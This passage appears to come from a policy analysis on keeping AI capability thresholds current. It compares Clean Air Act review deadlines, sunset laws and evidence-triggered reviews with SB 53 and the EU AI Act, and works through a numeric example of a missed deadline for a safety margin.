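Anyone affected can sue the EPA for missing a review deadline, and these lawsuits have produced many of the decisions. The 2008 cut in the lead limit came from a review under court order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Revising the National Ambient Air Quality Standard for Lead* (2010). A court also set the schedule for the 2015 ozone decision. According to Lion Technology's *EPA Proposes Keeping Current NAAQS for Nitrogen Dioxide*, the EPA had a year to reach a final decision on nitrogen dioxide after environmental groups sued over the overdue review. A court can make an agency decide, but it doesn't choose the limit. In these reviews, the EPA tightened the limits for lead and ozone and kept the one for nitrogen dioxide.

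Critics object that these lawsuits let outsiders set the agency's priorities. Yeatman (2014) argues that the EPA has far more duties with deadlines than it has the resources to meet, and that national environmental organisations file nearly all the deadline suits. For a 2005 study of duties under the 1990 amendments to the Act, EPA officials told GAO that responding to other lawsuits had contributed to missed deadlines. An agency required to complete a review by a fixed date therefore also needs the funding to do it.

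Lawsuits also fail to enforce reviews when the groups that usually sue fear the result. By April 2026 the EPA was overdue on its reviews for ozone, sulfur dioxide, nitrogen oxides, lead and carbon monoxide, but nobody was suing to force them. Jenner & Block's *NAAQS* (2026) explains that environmental groups want to avoid an unfavourable outcome. Under a similar AI law, safety groups might not sue over an overdue review if they expected the regulator to narrow the margin, even when new evidence supported a wider one.

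The Act's scientific advisory committee gives reviews some independence. It recommends changes about a year before each deadline, and the EPA has to explain any important departure from its advice. In 2020 the committee couldn't agree on whether to lower the annual limit for fine particles from 12 micrograms per cubic metre, and the EPA kept the limit. A committee with mostly new members later agreed unanimously that 12 was too high. Most members recommended 8 to 10, and in 2024 the EPA chose 9. One of the two members who served both times had changed position after seeing the newer evidence.

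The committee's advice also depends partly on who appoints it. The EPA has reconstituted the committee under the second Trump administration, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Regulatory Tracker*. The agency stopped defending its 2024 limit and asked the court to strike it down. The court refused in June 2026 because the agency had acted within its powers in setting the limit and had explained its reasons. A written record of advice and reasons can therefore protect a corrected number from the next administration, at least until it completes its own rulemaking.

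### Research on sunset clauses

Sunset clauses are supposed to prevent delay in revising a law, because the law expires if legislators do nothing. Gersen's *Temporary Legislation* (2007) examines the history of temporary statutes and how they shift power between institutions. Gersen favours them as a first response to newly recognised risks, because legislators can act on limited evidence and return to the subject when they know more. Sofia Ranchordás's comparative study, *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014), also defends temporary laws as a way to regulate under uncertainty. Both works are mainly legal and theoretical, so they explain how a sunset clause could improve a law but don't measure how often one does.

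Adler and Walker (2020) similarly argue that Congress should go back to renewing agencies' powers regularly, so that officials rely less on decades-old statutes to deal with problems nobody foresaw. Kysar (2011) disputes the general case for temporary laws, arguing that sunset clauses don't tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. In earlier work on tax law, Kysar argued that expiry dates also encourage lobbying, because interest groups have to win the same benefit again at each renewal.

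Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, and 35 other American states followed within about five years. These laws typically close an agency on a set date unless the legislature renews it. In a 1990 survey, the political scientist Richard Kearney found that 12 of the 36 states had repealed or suspended their laws. The reviews often took a lot of time and money.

In *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, Ryan Quandt reports on a more recent statistical study he conducted with Trey Jones. Sunsets for agencies had the most consistent economic benefits, though the results varied widely between states. Sunsets for individual rules helped only when legislators actually reviewed the rules and a rule lapsed unless they acted to keep it. Economic gains are a poor measure of safety, but the finding about renewal is relevant to the AI Act because the Commission's power over the compute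 threshold normally renews automatically, so its expiry date puts little pressure on anyone.

Expiry also changes who has bargaining power. The Mercatus Center's *Sunset Legislation in the States* finds that sunset reviews help legislatures influence agencies that might otherwise answer mainly to the executive. But a few politicians can use the same deadline against the rest of the legislature. In 2017 the board that licenses doctors in Texas was due to close unless legislators renewed it. Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick, who presides over the state senate, used the renewal bill to press for a special session on unrelated measures, including restrictions on transgender people's use of bathrooms. The governor called the session, and legislators renewed the board but didn't pass the bathroom restrictions.

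Congress let the federal security programme for high-risk chemical plants lapse in a similar way when the law behind it expired in July 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 to extend the law, but Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage in the Senate. The government lost its power to enforce security plans at about 3,200 sites, and Congress had still not restored it two years later. A capability margin that depends on regular renewal could also lapse despite wide support.

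### Review dates in AI laws

California's SB 53 uses the weakest of the five devices, a duty to report, whereas the vetoed SB 1047 would have imposed a duty to decide. Under SB 53, the state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". Only the legislature can adopt a change (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*), so a late or ignored report leaves the old threshold in place.

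The California Department of Technology held a public consultation that closed on 1 June 2026. Its online form asked about each of the three definitions and allowed other comments (California Department of Technology, *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*). The department must consider views from academics, industry, the open-source community and government. If a federal law or regulation adopts its own definition, the department must also align its recommendation with that definition as far as SB 53's purposes allow. In August 2026 the state's register of required reports didn't yet list a filed report (State of California, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*).

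According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, California's early decisions, including which companies to cover, will shape how the state manages AI risks for years. The consultation form had no question about capability margins, although people could raise them in the optional comments.

SB 53 could also allow for reviews triggered by evidence. A large developer's framework must describe how the company updates it, "including any criteria that trigger updates", according to the text in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025). A developer could promise to reconsider its margin whenever someone records an elicitation gain above k. The law would then require the company to keep that promise, although making it is voluntary.

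Article 112 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the Commission to assess every year whether to change the lists of prohibited practices and high-risk uses. By 2 August 2028 the Commission must also evaluate how the AI Office is working, including whether the office has enough powers and resources. It must report on the Act as a whole by 2 August 2029 and every four years after that. The yearly assessment doesn't cover the compute threshold or the safety margin in the code of practice, so the first full review that must cover them could come five years after the Act took effect. The Commission can act earlier, and the code has its own two-year review. If the Commission reports late, the existing rules stay in force.

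Among American federal proposals, the FRONTIER Act would require a review of its coverage thresholds every two years, and ARI's blueprint includes a nine-year sunset. A sunset clause can also limit deregulation. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws, after which the states would have regained their powers, but the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. The expiry of a safety law instead ends developers' duties, possibly at a time when models are much more dangerous than when the law passed.

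### What happens if the legislature misses its deadline

Suppose a statute sets the threshold at 40 hours and k at 3, and legislators have until 1 January to reconsider the margin. In November testers publish a gain of 5 that appears typical of current models. Duties should now start at 8 hours, but the legislature adjourns without voting.

Four developers have models that score 7, 10, 15 and 45 hours. If better elicitation multiplies each score by 5, the first model reaches only 35 hours, while the other three end up well above the threshold. The table shows which models have duties on 2 January under different clauses.

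| Clause | Duties start at | 7 hours | 10 hours | 15 hours | 45 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report or review by a set date | 13.3 hours | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Margin lapses, with no replacement | 40 hours | No | No | No | Yes |
| Margin lapses to a wider default, k = 6 | 6.7 hours | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Published gain starts a review | 13.3 hours until the review ends | No | No | Yes | Yes |
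| Published gain raises k to 5 at once | 8 hours | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Whole law lapses | Never | No | No | No | No |

A missed review leaves the margin as wrong as it was. A sunset clause that removes the margin without replacing it makes the error worse, because it releases the developer of the 15-hour model, which the old margin covered. Such a clause also gives developers a reason to prolong the debate, since they gain from any delay past the deadline.

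A lapse to a wider default reverses that incentive. Developers want legislators to act, and they have the data that legislators need. In contract law, Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner called such a rule a "penalty default", because it disadvantages the better-informed party and so encourages that party to reveal what it knows. But the 7-hour model's developer takes on unnecessary duties, and safety groups might try to block a vote if they preferred k = 6 to anything the legislature would pass.

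The default can't be too harsh, or legislators will keep suspending it. In 1997 Congress adopted a formula that limited Medicare's payments to doctors. When the formula began to require large cuts, Congress overrode it 17 times between 2003 and 2014, and repealed it in 2015. If a missed deadline raised k from 3 to 20, so that duties started at 2 hours, developers would have a strong case for an emergency exemption. A default of 5 or 6 is more likely to stay in force.

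The wider default also works badly when the old margin was already too wide. If gains had fallen to 1.5, duties could safely start at 26.7 hours, yet a missed deadline would move the start from 13.3 hours to 6.7. If ten models a year scored between 6.7 and 26.7 hours, and the duties cost $8 million per model, developers would spend $80 million a year on needless duties until the legislature acted, though they would at least tell legislators about the expense.

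### Reviews triggered by evidence

An evidence trigger starts a review when new evidence appears, rather than on a set date. One such review under the Clean Air Act was faster than a normal review but still took 33 months. In June 2021 the EPA decided to reconsider its limit on fine particles because of new studies. It published a supplement to its scientific assessment in May 2022 and the new limit in March 2024.

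Industry groups, and later the EPA itself, argued that the agency should have completed a thorough review first. The appeals court disagreed, because reviewing studies unlikely to affect the result could delay the decision without improving it. A margin statute could avoid this dispute by stating that an early change to k requires only a review of the new elicitation results.

Even with a short review, however, no duties apply to the 10-hour model in the example until the review ends. A statute could therefore raise k provisionally as soon as a qualified tester confirms the gain, and let developers argue for a narrower margin afterwards. The wider margin should stay until the regulator decides. If it expired after six months without a decision, developers would again benefit from delay.

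The trigger has to allow for ordinary variation. Suppose legislators accept that one model in 20 will gain more than the margin covers. If testers check 20 models a year, the chance that at least one exceeds a correctly chosen margin is

1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

A rule that widened the margin after any single gain above k would therefore widen a correct margin in most years. Requiring three such gains in a year would cut the chance of a false alarm to about 8%. The rule would still widen the margin about 79% of the time if the true share of models exceeding it had risen to one in five. These figures assume that the models' gains are independent, which they won't be if one new technique works on many of them. In that case the three gains would probably appear within weeks, so the rule would take effect sooner.

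Waiting for three cases is riskier when a single gain is very large. A statute could add a second trigger for any confirmed gain of, say, twice the margin. With k = 3, one gain of 6 would start duties at 6.7 hours while the regulator investigated whether other models were affected.

Evidence triggers also depend on someone looking for evidence and reporting it. A developer that discovers a gain of 5 has a reason to keep quiet if publishing it would bring new duties, and a competitor may have a reason to exaggerate one. The statute would need to make developers report large gains to the regulator and have an independent team repeat the test. It would also need a dated review as a backup, because a year without reported gains could mean the margin is wide enough or that nobody tested the models properly.
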